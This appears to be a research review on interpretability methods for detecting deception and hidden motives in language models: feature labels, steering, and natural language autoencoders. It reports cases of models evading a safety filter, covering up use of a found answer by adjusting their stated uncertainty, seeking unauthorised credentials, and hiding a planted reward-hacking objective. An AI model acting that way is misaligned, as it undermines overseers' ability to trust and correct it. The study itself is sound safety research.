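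When the model repeated a lie by translating it into Spanish, the probes classified most of its responses as honest. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the probes respond to any text containing a lie. The alien results are harder to interpret because, in the paper's example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth, so a low error rate there may partly reflect true answers. *Position* limits its conclusion to these probes and tests, and other detectors might do better.

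### When a label carries a claim about consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used the same kind of label to support a much more ambitious argument in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. They steered random combinations of features labeled as related to deception and role-play. The model output a claim to be conscious in 96 percent of trials when they turned these features down and in 16 percent when they turned them up.

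Berg and colleagues reason that if the model were only role-playing a conscious being, turning up features for role-play and deception should have made it claim consciousness more often. It made such claims less often, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* being conscious. They don't conclude that it is conscious.

Without the labels, the result is that turning down certain features makes a model say yes to this question more often. This does not show which answer is sincere. The argument depends on the features controlling honesty. As separate evidence for this, Berg and colleagues report that on 817 questions about common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. But a model can repeat a misconception by mistake, and turning the features up may have made it less accurate for other reasons.

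They also checked whether the steering had simply weakened the model's safety training. The steering had little effect on the model's willingness to produce violent or otherwise forbidden content, which makes that explanation less likely.

One of the features they used has the label "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Steering a feature with the same label in the same model did not stop the lies about snails and slugs. If the feature controlled honesty in general, turning it down should have made the model more truthful in the game too. The teams used different steering strengths and very different prompts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that a reader can't tell from the label alone what steering the feature will do.

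### What psychological labels are good for

Psychological language is common in the field. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used a language model to find sentences about AI systems in which "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024. They argue that human comparisons have helped researchers identify problems such as sycophancy and deception, but that relying on them too much leads researchers to neglect other approaches.

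*Position* accepts two arguments for keeping words such as "deception": they are short and easy for policymakers to understand, and they suggest what to look for. But it calls for each study to define its terms. "Deception" could mean, for example, that a model makes false statements that increase its reward when it has access to the correct information. The paper also accepts that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring, but not that it can justify describing an uncertain finding as settled.

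Labels sometimes do pick out something that isn't obvious from the text. Anthropic gives an example in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. After a safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features related to secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these things. This is better evidence about the model's own conduct than if such features were active while it read a detective novel. Anthropic still interprets it cautiously, concluding that the features tracked getting around a check but not a belief that this was wrong.

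Another of its interpretations relies more heavily on the labels. An earlier version of the model found the answer to its task in a database, used it, and adjusted its stated uncertainty to avoid looking suspicious. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, but no worrying features had been active during the search. This supports Anthropic's view that the model found the answer by accident.

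When the model later reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features related to "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model considered its explanation a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But sincere and insincere excuses can be worded much the same way, and by Anthropic's account, at least the search really had been unintentional. The adjusted uncertainty is stronger evidence of a cover-up, because the model openly reasoned about how to make that uncertainty look plausible.

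Even when a label correctly identifies a risky action, it may not predict the effect of steering. Anthropic studied an episode in which a model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Strongly raising a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused. Lowering the feature also reduced the search, but because the model used ordinary methods instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. Someone who knew only the label would probably expect raising the feature to make the model more reckless.

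## Written descriptions of single activations

A fixed label such as "unsafe and risky code" has to cover every input on which a feature is active. An activation verbalizer, a newer kind of tool, is a language model that writes a few sentences about what another model represents at a single token of an input. It works from an activation vector, the full list of activations at one layer.

Anthropic used a verbalizer on a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired. The model didn't, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But one of the verbalizer's descriptions contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

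A reader who sees the label "deception" still has to decide whether the model is deceiving someone or only processing a story about deception. The sentence about the constructed scenario already describes someone with a suspicion, so the reader has no such decision to make. Prose may therefore persuade readers more than a label does, though the main studies of verbalizers didn't test this.

Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in people's accounts of themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photos. Many participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A later analysis found few differences in language between these explanations and explanations of choices people had actually made.

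Descriptions are also harder to test than labels. Researchers can measure a label's recall and precision because it implies predictions about other inputs. A description of one activation vector covers only that case, so developers needed another way to score it.

### Turning activations into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced Anthropic's solution, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation vector where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor $R$ receives only those passages and outputs an estimate of the original vector.

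If $\mathbf{x}$ is the original vector, training reduces the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x})) \rVert^2.$$

The usual score is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

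Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the team started with examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. Claude saw the text but not the activations, so these examples were guesses. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this readable style.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, reports that the text becomes more informative as reconstruction improves. But the technical paper states that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activations.

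### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that ties a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and interprets that state as a decision to break bad news gently. The link to those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the interpretation could be false or missing without lowering the score. They compare this to a witness who can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out but doesn't know what the suspect did.

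An experiment in Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, supports the distinction. It used 40 conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched a conversation's activations more closely with that conversation's description than with a description of another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer match only 60.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

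The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The reconstructed vector already missed the real one by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to that error. If the two were exactly perpendicular, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ, \qquad \theta \approx 22.06^\circ.$$

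A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times the increase caused by a false claim in nearly the same words.

The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret because Denamganaï counted the verbalizer's original description as the true one, and such descriptions contain many false claims. If the original word "trademark" was wrong, we would have no reason to expect even a truth-sensitive reconstructor to do better with it than with "copyright".

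The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested the objective more directly by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one in the normal way and one from examples that Claude had deliberately made false. A Claude judge rated 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims about the text as false, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the first. Even with normal examples, the share of true claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent as reconstruction improved.

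The reconstructor may not have been using the falsehoods. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained only on descriptions of that last word explained 67 percent of the variance. A few correct words may therefore produce most of the score. That would still be a problem for readers, who get most of their impression from the sentences around those words.

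### How accurate the Claude descriptions are

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. According to the forum post's summary of Anthropic's figures, 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent about named people or things and 24 percent about details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention.

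Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs on neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true, but the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so a mistaken interpretation could recur too.

The accuracy figures also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Claims about what the model suspects or plans could be right at a higher or lower rate.

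The team also ran five evaluations where they could predict some of the information in the activations, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent on a classification task. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. The evaluations are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that a description tells a reader anything they couldn't learn from the text.

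### Corroboration by other methods

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92.

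In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and before the one obvious cue, the word "vodka". This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the faulty data existed independently of the verbalizer.

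The team also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activations. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In a second experiment, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model gave more odd numbers.

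Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld interpret it more weakly, suggesting that the edit works much like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the edited direction affects the answer, but a state with this effect could be described in several ways, and "belief" is only one of them.

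The same question arises when descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. The team sampled descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness of a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic and steering the model against test awareness both tended to lower the rate.

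These results show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in much the same way. Recognising that a text looks like a test is different from believing that one is being tested.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can check a description of a hidden motive if they planted the motive themselves. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

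Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why this model behaved oddly. Agents limited to talking to the model and using an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that connected this with known reward-model biases. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

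The NLA gave no benefit to agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training. These agents usually found the invented study almost at once. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### The privileged-information test

Even a correct description may not draw on information from inside the model under study. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) define information as privileged if a person can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by reading its input or asking it questions. They tested two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an ordinary language model, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

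For their first control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. The questions came from an existing benchmark and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

A verbalizer could therefore do well on this benchmark without any privileged information. It doesn't see the text, but it might recover the text from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues ran a second control, in which they trained a separate model to recover the input from the activations at one layer of Llama. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text. It got 82 percent of the currencies right, compared with 79 percent for LIT, and 76 percent of the sports, compared with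 84 percent for LIT. Most of LIT's success could thus come from recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

In the third control, Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by training the model under study on biographies of invented people that they withheld from the verbalizer. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time when the people's traits fitted stereotypes about their names, but only 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the traits among the people. When the countries, foods and other traits were also invented, both methods scored zero on everything.

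The zeros have another possible explanation. Li and colleagues took activations only from the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. The model may not retrieve a fact about a person until a later layer, in which case the fact would be missing from the activations given to the verbalizer.

Reversing the set-up avoids this difficulty. When only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people, LIT gave the "right" answer between 12 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to come from the verbalizer, since the other model had never encountered the invented foods and countries.

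Li and colleagues studied small models and didn't test NLAs, but related tools still have the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to answer questions about activations make things up and give vague answers, and that recovering the input text confounds their evaluation.

The third control also raises the question of whether Anthropic's verbalizer read the planted objective from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive Haiku model, so its weights could already have contained information about the Oxford study. It might have detected chocolate in a recipe and filled in the rest from its weights. The weaker result at the later layer is some evidence against this, because a verbalizer relying only on its weights should depend less on the layer.

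A better check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku model reading the same recipe. If the verbalizer still mentioned the Oxford study, that detail must have come from the verbalizer itself. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar check to a method that ranks possible concepts, keeping the list of concepts fixed while changing the model's state.

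### Secret words and hidden causes

A later test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) largely avoids both problems. It used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The verbalizer came from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not learned the secrets. It described each model's activations just as the model was about to reply, and Claude made three guesses at the word from the description. Claude's guesses became more accurate over most of the NLA's training.

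In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how the activations of a model keeping a word secret differ from those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of their models. If the prompt doesn't give the word away, the activations are its only plausible source.

| Test | Could the text supply the answer? | Could the verbalizer's own knowledge? |
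|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five evaluations | Yes | Yes, combined with the text |
| Planted objective | Not the invented study | Yes |
| Secret words | Not if the prompts give no clues | No, apart from lucky guesses |

But a secret word is simple, and models may represent it more clearly than a motive. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal things that a model can't report when asked. Qwen3-8B estimated a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions than from the text itself.

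The activations must have contained useful clues, but the verbalizer may have drawn the conclusions itself. It was first trained on examples that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading similar texts, and it may have picked up some of Claude's skill at interpreting style. Training Qwen on the same examples, with text in place of activations, would show how much this helped. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained information that Qwen missed.

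The evidence for these descriptions is weakest on why a model did something, which is what safety researchers usually want to know. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by editing prompts. One claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change whether a model misstated the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other methods that use activations predicted these effects no better than a method that used only the transcript.

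Their own test gave a similar result. They marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and asked whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Early in training, NLA descriptions became more useful for judging this, but they didn't become any more useful after that, even though reconstruction kept improving. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

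Bazzani and Mossing made a verbalizer's claims about the text substantially more accurate by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. In both cases, the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward did not directly train the verbalizer to make those claims more accurate.
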